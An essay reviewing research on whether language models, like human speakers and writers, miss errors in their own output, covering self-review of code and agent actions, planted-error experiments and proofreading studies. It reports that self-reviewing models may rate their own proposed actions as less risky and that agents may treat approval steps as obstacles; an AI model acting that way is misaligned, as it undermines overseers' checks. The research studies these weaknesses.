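# Whether a language model's knowledge of what it meant blinds it to errors in its own output

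## The question and the terms it needs

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what should come next. Self-review means having a model check its own output. People are said to miss errors in their own writing because they read what they meant rather than what they wrote. A model might miss its own errors for a similar reason, or for quite different ones.

In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) gave models school arithmetic word problems in which the model's own written reasoning contained a wrong intermediate result, such as 5 × 16 = 96 (the right value is 80). They then told the model to "audit your reasoning so far" and to name and correct anything that looked wrong. The open-weight model Qwen2.5-72B named the wrong result in 5 of 30 problems but gave the right final answer in 23, so at least 18 times it reached the correct answer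 without flagging the error.

The experimenters let the model solve each problem without error and then inserted a false line into its reasoning, so the mistake was not the model's own. They also kept only the problems where the model had continued past that line when given no help. Five in thirty is therefore a rate for hard cases, and is weak evidence of how often models overlook their own mistakes in ordinary use.

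Software companies already depend on self-review. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes an automated code reviewer at OpenAI that is the same underlying model that writes the code. It reviews every internal pull request (a proposed change to shared code), and by October 2025 it was also handling more than 100,000 external ones a day. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) points to coding agents that review their own patches and assistants that decide whether an action they have just proposed is safe. The easiest way to get such a judgment is to ask a follow-up question in the same conversation, which also saves money because the system can reuse earlier computation. Some developers use a separate agent instead. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues,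 2026) describes one that rules on risky actions, on the grounds that an agent working to finish a task is under pressure to treat an approval step as an obstacle.

*Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, in Communications of the ACM, quotes the researcher Liangming Pan on the once common belief that models could correct their own mistakes unaided. It also reports a survey by Ryo Kamoi and colleagues that identified the bottleneck as finding errors, which a model has to do before it can repair them.

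### What the reviewing model has in front of it

Before a model processes text, software splits it into tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. The model then writes its reply one token at a time. The context is everything the model can draw on while it writes. According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, it includes the conversation so far, any documents and tool results in it, and the reply in progress, and can be up to a million tokens long on some models. The model also holds the context as stored intermediate results, which may contain more information than the words do.

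A conversation reaches the model as a list of messages, each with a role. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) names five roles: system (from OpenAI), developer, user, assistant (the model) and tool (the output of a program the model has called). A chat template, a fixed format with special markers, shows the model where each message begins and which role it has. The application sets the role, and developers may send "assistant" messages that the model never wrote. Experimenters use this to plant errors in messages labeled as the model's own.

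The model's own turn is the part of the transcript labeled "assistant". Anthropic's developer documentation page *Thinking* counts everything up to the end of the model's full response as one turn, including any tool calls and their results, so an agent may edit several files and run the tests in a single turn.

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) has one of the simplest illustrations of what the label can do. The model is asked what 1 + 1 makes, and the question is followed by the sentence "The answer is 3". If that sentence is in the user's message, the model replies that the answer is 2, but if it is at the start of the model's own turn, the model stops there without correcting it. Tsui worked mainly with open models, partly because most commercial models do not let outsiders write the start of a reply.

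Many current models also write out reasoning before they answer. Sometimes this reasoning is visible in the transcript, as in the arithmetic experiment, but the large companies mostly hide it. OpenAI shows users and developers a summary at most. Anthropic returns either a summary or an empty field, along with an encrypted copy that the developer can send back with the next request. Whether a model still has its earlier reasoning when asked to check its work depends on the version. Recent Claude models keep reasoning from earlier turns in context, while older ones lose it when the user sends a new message.

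Changing models can also remove the reasoning. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* gives the example of a conversation that moves from Claude Fable 5.1 to Claude Opus 5.5. Opus 5.5 cannot read the earlier model's reasoning, so the system drops it without raising an error. When a developer passes a whole conversation to a second model, that model may therefore not receive the reasoning in which the first model worked out what to write.

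### Three ways to arrange a review

In same-conversation review, the model checks its work with the conversation that produced it still in context. Khullar and colleagues distinguish two versions, one where the model produces and rates the work in the same turn, and one where it rates the work in the next turn, when the user asks. In fresh-session review, the same model reviews the work in a new conversation, where the work normally appears inside a user message. In cross-model review, a different model reviews the work, usually also in a new conversation.

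In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) compares all three on the same 30 pieces of code and text, and acknowledges that it is hard to change one thing at a time. For instance, the same-conversation reviewer could see the original request, whereas the main fresh-session reviewer received only the finished work. A difference between their results could therefore come from losing the conversation or from losing the request. The request matters because a reviewer who never saw it cannot tell that a well-written function does the wrong job.

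### Four possible causes of a missed error

Reading by intention is the usual explanation for why human writers miss their own errors. The reviewer goes by the intended text, the one the author was set to produce, instead of the text on the page. In the arithmetic example, the model had already solved the problem, so it might treat the line as though it read 80. Reading by intention can only explain why a reviewer misses slips, where the written text differs from the intended text. If the model had been set to write 96 all along, the two texts would match and the explanation would not apply.

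Another possibility is that the model is lenient towards its own turn. Khullar and colleagues call one form of this self-attribution bias, in which a model rates the same action as more correct or less risky when the layout of the conversation presents the action as its own. Chen and colleagues suggest instead that training gives models much practice in responding to claims from users and tools but hardly any in identifying and rejecting a line of their own reasoning, so a model told to audit itself just solves the problem again. Both accounts attribute the missed errors to the label that marks the text as the model's own, and for most purposes they predict the same thing.

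Self-preference is a model's tendency to favour familiar text. A model may score a passage highly because it resembles what the model would have written, even in a new conversation with no hint of the author. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) report in *When Does Verification Pay Off?* that models often favour solutions that resemble their own reasoning.

A model may also miss an error out of ignorance. Tsui distinguishes a model that cannot correct an error from one that could but does not. Ignorance is a poor explanation for an error in 5 × 16, but a good one for an error about an obscure historical date or a rarely used software function. When author and reviewer both lack the knowledge, they make a shared error, and each will find the other's version convincing.

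The table shows the results to expect from each cause, compared with when the model reviews its own errors in the same conversation. It assumes that only one cause is acting and that the two models are equally capable.

| Cause | Same model, fresh session | Different model, fresh session | Error planted in the model's own turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading by intention | Fewer misses | Fewer misses, but no gain over the same model in a fresh session | Missed if the model had already worked out the right version |
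| Leniency towards its own turn | Fewer misses | Fewer misses, but no gain over the same model in a fresh session | Missed as often as its own errors |
| Liking for familiar text | No change | Fewer misses, especially if the models write differently | Fewer misses if the planted wording is unlike the model's |
| Ignorance | No change | Fewer misses only where the second model knows better | Caught if the model knows the right answer |

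A fresh session should reduce both reading by intention and leniency, so an improvement there does not show which of them caused the model to miss errors. To distinguish them, an experimenter can keep the conversation in place and show the model the same wrong line again under another role, such as the output of a calculator. If the model was being lenient because the line was labeled as its own, it should now object, but if it was reading by intention, it should still miss the error, because everything that conveyed the intention is still in its context. Chen and colleagues designed their experiment in roughly this way.

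Real cases will be messier than the table, because several causes can act on one error and two models are rarely equally able. Song says of his own results that replacing the reviewer changes its capability as well as its identity.

### How to score a review

Suppose a document contains 10 errors and a reviewer reports 8 problems, of which 6 are real. Recall is the share of errors that the reviewer found, here 6 of 10, or 60%. Precision is the share of reported problems that are real, here 6 of 8, or 75%.

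F1 combines precision and recall into one number, which is twice their product divided by their sum. In this example it is about 67%. F1 is low if either precision or recall is low. A reviewer who reported 100 problems, including all 10 errors, would have perfect recall but only 10% precision, and an F1 of about 18%.

Some reviewers give a rating instead of a list, and their accuracy is usually measured by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a randomly chosen sound piece of work gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen flawed one, with ties counting half. If two working patches get 9 and 6 and two broken ones get 7 and 2, the working patch has the higher rating in three of the four possible pairings, so the AUROC is 0.75. Random ratings would score 0.5 on average.

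AUROC does not detect uniform leniency, which matters for self-review. If a lenient model adds one point to every rating in that example, the order of the patches stays the same and so does the AUROC. But if the rule is to approve anything rated 8 or more, the extra point lets through the broken patch that had a 7, when previously only the patch rated 9 would have passed.

Researchers use the term "false positive" for opposite mistakes. Lu and colleagues count an accepted answer as a positive, so a false positive is flawed work that the reviewer approves. Song counts a reported defect as a positive, so a false positive is a false alarm. Precision therefore means the share of accepted answers that are correct in Lu and colleagues' usage, and the share of reported defects that are real in Song's.

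In a second example, a reviewer checks 100 patches, of which 80 are sound and 20 are flawed. It approves 72 of the sound patches and 10 of the flawed ones, so it raises a false alarm on 8 of 80 sound patches (10%) and wrongly accepts 10 of 20 flawed ones (50%). Of the 82 approved patches, 72 are sound, or about 88%, up from 80% before the review. Lu and colleagues call this difference verifier gain, and here it is about 8 percentage points. Verifier gain is a more demanding measure than accuracy, because a reviewer that approved all 100 patches would be right 80% of the time but have a gain of zero.

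Whether missed errors or false alarms matter more depends on what the review is for. Trębacz and colleagues deliberately gave up some recall for precision, because engineers stop using a reviewer that wastes their time. To score a finding, they multiply the chance that it is right by the loss it would prevent, then subtract the effort of checking it and the chance that it is wrong times the harm of a false alarm. With invented figures, a finding that would save an hour, takes five minutes to check and wastes ten more if wrong is worth reporting once its chance of being right exceeds about 21%. The score does not account for errors that the reviewer does not report.

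Those unreported errors are the main concern for an overseer who uses the review to decide what may run. The overseer needs a low rate of wrong acceptance, and needs to have measured it on the model's own work in the set-up that will be used. Khullar and colleagues warn that tests on fixed examples from elsewhere can make a self-reviewing model look more reliable than it is. Approval from the reviewer with a gain of 8 points was useful but fell well short of a guarantee, because about one in eight of the patches it approved was flawed.

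## How speakers detect slips in their own speech

People often correct themselves aloud, and each correction shows what went wrong and how soon the speaker noticed. According to Gauvin and Hartsuiker's *Towards a New Model of Verbal Monitoring* (2020), speakers revise about one utterance in ten. The review also cites a collection of spontaneous slips in which speakers corrected 70–80% of sound errors (such as "bood geer" for "good beer") and 50–63% of word errors. These figures probably underestimate the share of errors that speakers notice, since a speaker may notice a slip and not bother to correct it.

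Researchers disagree about how speakers do this. The disagreement matters for self-review because the two main theories give the speaker's intention different jobs.

### The perceptual loop

Levelt (1983), in *Monitoring and self-repair in speech*, proposed that people check their own speech with the same system they use to understand other people's. A speaker begins with a message, the meaning they want to convey before they have put it into words. The production system finds words for the message, puts them in order and gives them sounds. The result is inner speech, a plan for pronunciation that the speaker can attend to before saying it. Articulation then turns the plan into overt speech.

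The comprehension system takes in both inner and overt speech and works out their meaning. A monitor compares that meaning with the original message, or with as much of it as the speaker still remembers. It also checks the speech against general standards such as grammar and loudness. This theory later became known as the perceptual loop, with an inner loop for inner speech and an outer loop for the speaker's own voice.

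In Levelt's perceptual loop theory, speakers check their own speech with the same system they use to understand others. He had two reasons for preferring this to a theory with error monitors inside the production system. People can already spot errors when others speak, so a separate device for their own speech would duplicate that ability. Speakers also seem to have access only to what they mean and to the finished product, not to the steps in between.

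Levelt's data came from 53 Dutch-speaking adults who described patterns of colored dots so that a listener could draw them. Their 2,809 descriptions contained 959 repairs, and the number per person ranged from 1 to 49. One speaker said, in translation, "Go from left again to, uh, from pink again to blue." The speaker stopped three syllables after the wrong word, "left", hesitated ("uh"), and then restarted one word before the error, at "from". Most repairs had these three phases: an interruption, a stretch of hesitation or editing, and a new attempt. Not all 959 were slips, because Levelt also counted hesitations on their own and cases where the speaker replaced something correct but ambiguous.

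Suppose a speaker means to direct the listener to the blue dot, but the production system picks the word "red". Inner speech now contains "to the red dot", from which the comprehension system derives the meaning RED. The message still contains BLUE, so the monitor detects the mismatch and alerts the speaker. If this happens fast enough, the listener hears "to the r–, uh, to the blue dot". If the inner loop misses the slip, the speaker can still catch it on hearing their own voice say "red". Someone who has only a recording of "to the red dot" can't catch the slip, because the phrase itself contains no linguistic error.

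### Evidence for an inner loop

The best evidence that speakers check their speech before hearing it is how quickly they stop after an error. In *Temporal aspects of self-monitoring for speech errors*, Nooteboom and Quené (2019) list the durations that Hartsuiker and Kolk assumed in their computer model of Levelt's theory: 50 milliseconds to hear a word, 100 to understand it, 50 to compare it with the target and 150 to halt speech, or 350 in total. Gauvin and Hartsuiker put the total at 350–400 milliseconds. Real interruptions fall into two clusters about 500 milliseconds apart, and the earlier one peaks only about 140 milliseconds after the error begins, too soon for the speaker to have reacted to hearing it. Levelt recorded one speaker who stopped after a single consonant of the wrong word, "v– horizontal". When Hartsuiker and Kolk switched off their model's inner loop, which checks words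 before they are spoken, the model took much longer to stop than real speakers do.

Although this inner check works early, Nooteboom and Quené think it seldom prevents a slip altogether, because stopping speech takes longer than starting it. In Hartsuiker and Kolk's model, a speaker who detects an error in the speech plan stops, on average, about 200 milliseconds after starting to pronounce it.

Speakers seem to catch some slips before saying them aloud. In experiments that provoke people into swapping the first sounds of two words, participants made fewer swaps when the result would have been obscene, as with "tool kits". Their skin response, a sign of arousal, rose on those trials even when they said the words correctly. The most likely explanation is that they had made the slip internally and suppressed it.

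Lackner and Tuller played loud noise to speakers to keep them from hearing themselves. The speakers still detected 84% of errors in where the tongue or lips close (a "d" for a "g"), compared with 92% with normal hearing. But for errors in whether the vocal cords vibrate (a "d" for a "t"), detection fell from 72% to 19%. Levelt (1992), in *The Perceptual Loop Theory Not Disconfirmed*, argues that this drop was larger because a "d" and a "t" differ more in sound. He also points out that speakers detected their errors faster under noise, as expected if they were relying on the shorter inner route.

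The theory attributes late detections to hearing, but Nooteboom and Quené found that noise did not reduce even these. They suggest that speakers may notice these errors by feeling their own mouth movements. So there is good evidence that speakers can check their speech without hearing it, but this does not establish that the check uses the comprehension system.

### Conflict between competing words

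In 2011 Nozari, Dell and Schwartz proposed that speakers can detect an error without comprehending anything. Roelofs, who disagrees with them, describes their model in *Self-Monitoring in Speaking* (2020). When someone names a picture of a cat, features such as FELINE and ANIMAL become active and pass activation to the words connected to them. "Dog" receives some too, since a dog is an animal. After eight time steps the model selects the most active word and measures the conflict, which is high when the top two words are almost equally active. It then does the same for the sounds of the word. If the conflict at either level exceeds a set criterion, the model treats its response as an error.

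In an invented example, "cat" normally reaches an activation of 0.9 and "dog" 0.3. If random noise leaves "cat" at 0.50 and "dog" at 0.55, the speaker says "dog", but the gap of only 0.05 triggers an error signal. This process doesn't identify "cat" as the right word. Nozari (2020), in *A Comprehension- or a Production-Based Monitor?*, compares it to a smoke detector, which signals that a fire is likely without any knowledge of what a fire is.

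In simulations, Nozari and her colleagues found a criterion that caught about half of the model's errors and wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of correct words. A wrong word that easily beats the alternatives causes little conflict, so the criterion would miss it.

The idea avoids a problem with older theories that put a monitor at each stage of production. In those theories, each stage compares its output with its own copy of the correct answer, and Nozari asks why a stage that had the correct answer would not have produced it. She also points to people with aphasia, a language impairment caused by brain damage, who sometimes reject a word without being able to replace it ("dog… no"). Such bare rejections were more common for errors of meaning (38%) than for errors of sound (8%). This evidence is weaker than it looks, because Levelt's monitor compares meanings, and a patient may know that the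 picture does not show a dog while being unable to find the word "cat".

The conflict account explains less than Levelt's. It does not explain how people notice errors in someone else's speech, where there is no production process to monitor, and Gauvin and Hartsuiker object that it has no mechanism for repair. Nooteboom and Quené partly answer this objection. They found that speakers often begin the repair with no pause after breaking off, which suggests that the correct word had stayed active and was ready to use.

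Brain recordings have not settled the matter either. An electrical response called the error-related negativity appears around the time a person starts to make a mistake, both in speech and in button-pressing tasks. Supporters of the conflict account take this as a sign of one general-purpose monitor. Roelofs replies that separate monitors for language and movement could both send signals to the same brain region, and he cites a picture-naming study in which the electrical response was smaller when conflict was higher.

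### Patients who miss only their own errors

If people use one comprehension system to check both their own speech and other people's, damage to it should impair both kinds of checking. Gauvin and Hartsuiker describe patients who do not fit this prediction. Some understood speech well and noticed other people's errors but missed their own. Another patient, a woman with physically intact hearing, had lost almost all ability to understand speech or recognize other sounds. She still corrected many of her own sound errors, but ignored her errors of meaning.

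The conflict account instead predicts that error detection depends on how well the production system works. In her doctoral thesis, *Is comprehension necessary for error detection?*, Nozari (2011) found a strong correlation between patients' production skills and their ability to detect their own errors, and no significant correlation with comprehension. The published version of the study covered 29 patients. The share of meaning errors that a patient caught depended on the estimated strength of the connections between meanings and words, and the share of sound errors depended on the estimated strength of the connections between words and sounds.

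Roelofs replies that a monitor that uses comprehension also has to compare the result with something, so an injury could spare comprehension but damage the comparison. He adds that the woman who could not recognize sounds may have had an intact inner loop, since she did rather well at picking out pictures whose names rhymed. He also cites a study of 48 patients that did find a correlation between comprehension and self-monitoring. Finally, he notes that Nozari's patients rejected or corrected their words after saying them aloud, so they could have been using the outer loop, which her theory also assigns to comprehension. Nozari answers that a listener hears only the final output, so if the patients had been listening to themselves, their success at catching meaning errors and sound errors should not have correlated with how well two separate parts of the production system worked.

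Gauvin and Hartsuiker conclude that the patient evidence cannot be reconciled with the perceptual loop. That seems right for the simplest version, in which speakers monitor their speech only through comprehension. Roelofs's version survives, but he holds that good comprehension is neither necessary nor sufficient for good self-monitoring, and it is hard to see what pattern of impairments would then count against his version. In *On (Correctly Representing) Comprehension-Based Monitoring in Speaking* (2020), his rejoinder to Nozari, the two still disagree about whether a comprehension-based monitor has to be conscious and deliberate. Nozari does not think one mechanism can do everything. She considers comprehension well suited to judging whether an utterance fits the listener and the situation, and conflict well suited to regulating word choice.

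### Stopping on cue, and other people's errors

Slevc and Ferreira (2006), in *Halting in single word production*, tested the comparison step in healthy speakers. Participants named pictures and tried to stop whenever they heard or saw a word that differed from the picture's name. If the monitor compares meanings, a word close in meaning to the intended one should be harder to tell apart from it, and this should affect stopping. Similarity of meaning had no effect, but similarity of sound did, as did the word's emotional charge in one experiment.

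Slevc and Ferreira conclude that the loop compares sounds. This fits badly with Levelt's view that a speaker who says "chair" for "table" notices the slip because the two concepts do not match. But the experiments do not favor the conflict account, because the stop word came from outside and did not compete in participants' own planning as a slip would. The task also required a very quick reaction, so a slower check on meaning could exist but come too late to affect the results.

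Researchers also commonly compare how many errors people detect in their own speech and in other people's. The direction of the difference seems to depend on the study. In their review, Gauvin and Hartsuiker report that people detect more errors in other people's speech, which seems to support the idea that authors are blind to their own slips. They later state that detection is frequently better for one's own speech, because a speaker has an inner route for detecting errors as well as an outer one.

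Where speakers do worse than listeners, a simple explanation unrelated to intention is that speakers are busy. In an experiment Nozari cites, counting aloud slowed people by an average of 62 milliseconds while they monitored their inner speech for a particular sound. Levelt adds that speaking and listening have very different aims, so he would not expect people to miss the same errors in both. A person who reviews a finished text is at least not busy producing it.

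### Hearing a word one did not say

Unlike the studies above, *Speakers' acceptance of Real-Time Speech Exchange indicates that we use auditory feedback* (Lind, Hall and colleagues, 2014) tested what happens when speakers hear themselves say a word they neither intended nor said. Its 78 participants named the ink color of 250 color words (a Stroop test, in which the word "green" might appear in gray) while hearing their own voices through sound-isolating headsets. On four trials, the experimenters blocked the participant's voice and simultaneously played a recording of the same person saying a different color. Participants said "gray" and heard themselves say "green", or the reverse. The two words sound alike in Swedish (*grå* and *grön*). The question "What did you say?" then appeared on the screen.

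When the timing was accurate to within a few milliseconds, participants detected only 32% of the exchanges. With worse timing they detected 55.5%, according to a companion article by Lind and colleagues, *Auditory feedback of one's own voice is used for high-level semantic monitoring* (2014). Across both conditions, 91 exchanges went undetected. In 35 of them the participant reported the inserted word. In 15 they corrected themselves immediately ("I mean gray"), and in 27 they gave the right color but said in an interview afterwards that they had been correcting a mistake. The remaining 14 were inconclusive. Lind and colleagues therefore count 85% of undetected exchanges as cases where people believed they had said the word they heard. They argue that speakers often don't know in detail what they are going to say and find out partly by listening.

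Lind and colleagues answered three objections from critics in *Auditory feedback is used for self comprehension* (2015). They had left out every trial after a participant's first detection, and the critics calculated that participants had in fact detected 73% of the exchanges. Lind and colleagues replied that anyone who has caught one exchange starts looking for more, which is not how people normally listen to themselves. They also gave the detection rate for each participant's first exchange alone, which needs no such exclusion. That rate, 38%, is the fairest figure, and it means that most participants missed the first exchange.

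The critics also said that a voice in headphones is unlike one's own voice in one's head, so any voice might have had the same effect. Lind and colleagues accepted this but did not think it weakened their argument. The critics also argued that the Stroop test uses up the mental control that monitoring requires. Lind and colleagues thought the test made monitoring unusually easy, because each trial had one right answer and the participants could remember seeing it. They conceded that they did not know how far the result applies to ordinary conversation.

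The experiment is less damaging to Levelt's theory than the paper reporting it suggests. In 42 of the 91 cases, participants noticed that the word they heard was wrong and set out to correct it, as the outer loop predicts for a real slip. Their only mistake was thinking the error was their own. The result is harder to reconcile with the inner loop, which had just passed the correct word, because participants believed what they heard instead. The similarity of *grå* and *grön* may also have made the exchange harder to notice, if Slevc and Ferreira are right that the comparison relies on sound.

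The result fits poorly with the idea that people perceive what they meant. Someone who heard the intended word instead of the one in the headphones would have answered correctly and had no mistake to report. Only the 14 inconclusive cases could fit that description. However, the recordings were clear and somewhat louder than normal speech, and expectation might have more effect on how people hear a faint or garbled word.

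### The intention as a standard

Nozari points out that in Levelt's theory the comprehension system processes everyone's speech in the same way but checks it against different things. It checks another person's speech against the listener's understanding of the conversation so far, and a speaker's own speech against the intended message. A speaker describing a picture who says "red" for "blue" can therefore catch the slip even if the sentence still makes sense and a listener who can't see the picture could not detect it. Intention also matters in the conflict account, although the monitor does not check speech against it. The intention activates the right word, and without that activation the wrong word would have no competitor and there would be no conflict to detect.

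If a language model resembles speakers in this respect, a reviewer that no longer has the original conversation loses both a possible source of bias and something to check the output against.

Both monitors can miss an error that comes from the message itself, because the message is the basis for judging the speech. If a speaker wrongly believes that the dot is blue, neither monitor would flag "blue". Levelt's monitor does check the message against its context, so a speaker may replace "from there" with "from the green node" if "there" is ambiguous.

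Intention might also interfere with the check itself. Roelofs holds that when people monitor their own speech, the words and sounds they have selected directly activate their counterparts in the comprehension system, whereas a listener has to work everything out from the sound. He uses this to explain how people can still monitor themselves when they understand others poorly. The same shortcut could make speakers seem to hear the word they planned when they have said something else, although the speech-exchange experiment gives little evidence of this.

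The evidence is better for a related effect. Nooteboom found that speakers detect fewer sound errors in proverbs and clichés than in new phrases, and he attributed this to people paying less attention to words they can predict. Authors can predict their own text better than most people can, but a listener who knows a proverb can predict it too, so this result concerns familiar wording in general, regardless of who wrote or said it.

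## Whether writers miss more errors in their own text

If people look less closely at words they can predict, authors should be poor at proofreading their own work. In 1967 the reading researcher Kenneth Goodman treated this failing as a fact that a theory of reading had to explain. He argued that readers use only a little of the print and guess most of what a text says. His example was a highly skilled reader who rereads his own paper and misses the same misprints every time.

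Researchers who recorded readers' eye movements later showed that Goodman's theory was largely wrong, because skilled readers look directly at most words. His example could still be true for other reasons. Several experiments have tested it, with conflicting results.

### Familiar text is easier to check

In *Proofreading familiar text* (Levy, 1983), some participants read a short, error-free passage several times and then proofread a version with misspellings. They found more of the misspellings than participants who had never seen the passage. If knowing a text led people to skim it, they should have found fewer. *Automaticity as a Hidden Cost of Expertise* (Burgoyne, 2019), a doctoral thesis that reviews this research, puts the gain at about 10% and adds that the participants who knew the passage also worked faster.

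Levy's misspellings were not real words ("ahout" for "about"), so participants might have found them by scanning for odd strings of letters without reading. In *Processing changes across reading encounters* (1986), Levy and three colleagues tested this by using errors that were real words in the wrong place, such as a swap of "sail" and "sale". Familiarity helped participants find these too, so they must have been paying attention to the meaning. They also read a passage faster each time they reread it, without missing more errors.

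Levy and Begin (1984), in *Proofreading familiar text*, explained the benefit of familiarity in terms of attention. Someone who already understands a passage needs less effort to follow it and can give more attention to the letters and words. Their participants still analyzed both the print and the meaning of familiar passages, but more efficiently.

Two later studies changed the misspellings at every reading, so readers couldn't rely on remembering where they were. In *Fluent Rereading* (Levy, Di Persio and Hollingshead, 1992), people read the same text four or five times. The readers got faster, and they detected errors as well as before or better. In *Repeated Readings* (Levy, Nicholls and Kohen, 1993), children in grades 3 to 5 detected misspellings better on later readings of a story.

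These results suggest that writers should be good at proofreading their own work, since few people know a text better. Burgoyne points out that writers can also compare what is on the page with what they meant to write. But Levy's participants had only read the passages, and writing a text might make a person familiar with it in a different way.

### The experiment behind the common belief

Daneman and Stainton (1993) compared how well students proofread their own essays and other students' essays. They gave students 30 minutes to write an essay on student life and, 20 minutes later, asked them to proofread an essay into which the experimenters had inserted 24 errors. One error was "like" for "life" in "The best part of student like is socializing." Some students proofread their own essay. Others proofread another student's essay, either without having seen it or after reading an error-free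 version three times. All the students knew that the experimenters had added errors.

According to Burgoyne, the share of errors that students found was about 20 percentage points lower in their own essay than in another student's essay that they had read beforehand. Reading the other essay beforehand helped, as in Levy's work. Students who had done so found 7 points more of its errors than students who had not. Together, these differences imply that students did about 13 points worse on their own essay than on one they had never seen.

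In a second experiment, students waited two weeks before proofreading and then did as well on their own essay as on a familiar essay by someone else. Daneman and Stainton concluded that the problem was extreme familiarity rather than authorship itself. They proposed that students who had just written an essay examined only an occasional word, which reminded them of what came next, and filled in the rest from memory. This expectation-driven reading is close to what reading by intention would mean for a written text.

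The evidence for this is thin, because the first experiment had only 10 students in each group. Daneman and Stainton did not report how much students' scores varied, but Burgoyne's students, who did nearly the same task, had a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points. That implies a margin of error of roughly 10 points either way for a gap between two groups of 10. The 20-point gap is therefore unlikely to be pure chance, though the true gap could be anywhere from about 10 to 30 points. The 7-point benefit of familiarity is too small to distinguish from chance on these data alone.

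The evidence for recovery after two weeks is also indirect. Nobody in the second experiment proofread immediately, so the evidence comes from comparing two experiments with different students.

### Results that point the other way

Pilotti and Chodorow (2009) asked people to find and correct errors in a passage of their own and in one by another person. A computer program had inserted the errors by replacing function words (short grammatical words such as "of" and "or") with other real words, a kind of error that spell-checkers tend to miss. The results favored the idea that a wrong word stands out to writers because they know their own text so well, over the idea that they overlook it because the text is so predictable to them. Pilotti and Chodorow also suggested that large changes to the typeface could make these errors less noticeable to the writer, contrary to the usual advice to print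 a draft in a new font before checking it.

In a study published in 2022, Burgoyne and his colleagues set out to repeat Daneman and Stainton's experiment with more people and an eye tracker. In the first experiment, 63 students at Michigan State University typed an essay of about 500 words on student life in 20 minutes. While the students took a reading test, the experimenter corrected every mistake in their essays, and a program then inserted 20 new ones. Half were real words ("like" for "life") and half were not ("nofes" for "notes"). Then 33 students proofread their own essay and 30 proofread someone else's. They knew about the inserted errors and were told not to go back and reread.

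In Burgoyne's experiment, students who proofread their own essay found 88.6% of the errors, and students who proofread another person's found 83.3%. If authorship made no difference, a gap at least this large would appear about 6% of the time (*p* = .059). Researchers usually require less than 5%, so this is not good evidence that authors are better. It is fairly good evidence against a disadvantage as large as the one Daneman and Stainton reported, because Burgoyne calculated that his experiment had a 98% chance of detecting an effect of the size he attributed to theirs.

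A week later, 48 of the students returned and switched tasks, so anyone who had proofread their own essay now received someone else's. In a second experiment, with 100 new students, half spent five minutes memorizing the essay before proofreading it. Burgoyne hoped this would make students overfamiliar with their own essays.

| Burgoyne's comparison | Errors found in own essay | Errors found in another's essay | *p*-value |
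|---|---|---|---|
| About 20 minutes after writing | 88.6% | 83.3% | .059 |
| One week after writing | 84.1% | 87.7% | .158 |
| Second experiment, no memorizing | 85.4% | 85.6% | .951 |
| Second experiment, after memorizing | 82.8% | 88.8% | .051 |

After a week the gap had reversed, though it was small enough to be due to chance. Daneman and Stainton's account predicts the opposite, because if extreme familiarity is the problem, authors should improve as they forget the text. However, students found significantly fewer non-word errors in their own week-old essays (87.3% against 93.8%). This surprised Burgoyne, who suggested that the other students might have been more motivated or might have learned what to look for.

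The last row of the table is the best support in Burgoyne's data for the common belief. Memorizing seemed to make students slightly worse on their own essay and slightly better on someone else's, as he had predicted. The difference between these two effects (the interaction) tests his prediction directly, and it was not significant (*p* = .194). With 25 students per group, the experiment had only about an even chance of detecting a moderate effect, so it may have missed a real one.

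Burgoyne explains his first result by suggesting that his students were familiar with their essays but not overfamiliar. This is possible, but he told them to write quickly and not worry about quality, much as Daneman and Stainton had told their students, so it is unclear why only one group would have become overfamiliar after 20 minutes. Burgoyne also could not confirm that memorizing their essays made students know them better. Students who had memorized their essay recognized 9.8 out of 10 sentences correctly, compared with 9.6 for those who had not. Without an independent measure of overfamiliarity, the theory can explain almost any result, since familiarity is supposed to help up to some unknown point and then do harm.

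### Whether authors really look less closely

Burgoyne's eye tracker recorded fixations, the brief pauses in which the eye takes in part of a line. A reader who relies on expectation should make fewer fixations, with longer jumps between them. In the first experiment, students made an average of 661 fixations when they proofread their own essay, 15% fewer than the 777 they made on someone else's. Their jumps were also longer on their own essay, and both differences were statistically significant.

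This looks like the pattern Daneman and Stainton proposed, but authors did not find fewer errors. Across all the students, those who made more fixations found more errors, so the authors' lighter reading should have led them to find fewer. Knowing the text may have made up for looking at it less. Authors did especially well on real-word errors, finding 89.4% against 80.0%, and knowing what the sentence should say helps in finding these errors.

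Even in their own essays, students averaged about 1.3 fixations per word. Some of those were second looks at the same word, but the figure is hard to reconcile with the idea that they read only an occasional word and filled in the rest. The difference between authors and other readers also did not reappear in the second experiment among students who did not memorize anything, where authors made 809 fixations and other readers made 805. Authors looked less only after memorizing, with 707 fixations against 857 for other readers, and finished about half a minute sooner.

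Burgoyne did not analyze whether students had looked at the errors they missed. A student who looks straight at "like" and reads "life" is reading by intention in the strict sense. Skipping the word is a different mistake and could have a simpler remedy, such as reading more slowly.

### What planted errors leave out

All of these studies used planted errors, so the experimenters knew where every error was and could put the same number into each essay. They could also give authors and other readers the same kinds of error. If Burgoyne had left students' own mistakes in place, some essays would have contained many and others few, and he could not have told whether a student had overlooked a mistake or did not know it was one.

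Planted errors are also a reasonable test of whether writers see what they meant to write instead of what is on the page. A student who meant "life" and finds "like" faces the same mismatch whether they mistyped the word or a program changed it. Burgoyne compares the student to an author whose editor has made unwanted changes.

But the method excludes errors that come from ignorance, such as a misspelling that the writer believes is correct. Burgoyne removed these when he cleaned up the essays, and he avoided planting commonly confused pairs such as "their" and "there". Errors of this kind can make a large difference in ordinary writing. Suppose a draft contains 10 errors, of which 6 are slips and 4 come from ignorance. If the author and a colleague who can recognize all 10 each catch 85% of the errors they can recognize, the author will find about 5 and the colleague 8 or 9. The author would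 seem to be blind to their own mistakes, although both people read with equal care.

Burgoyne also excluded errors that only the author could have caught. When the program changed a word and the sentence still made sense, he ran it again until the result was nonsense. If an author types "not" for "now" in "the library is now open on Sundays", a stranger has no reason to object, but the author can catch the slip by comparing the sentence with what they meant, as speakers do according to the perceptual loop theory. Authors have almost no chance to do this in the experiments.

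The two omissions work in opposite directions, so planted errors could make authors look better or worse at catching errors than they are in ordinary work. The balance will depend on the text and the people. A student who is weak at spelling probably gains more from another reader, while an engineer who mistypes a measurement may be the only person who can notice the mistake.

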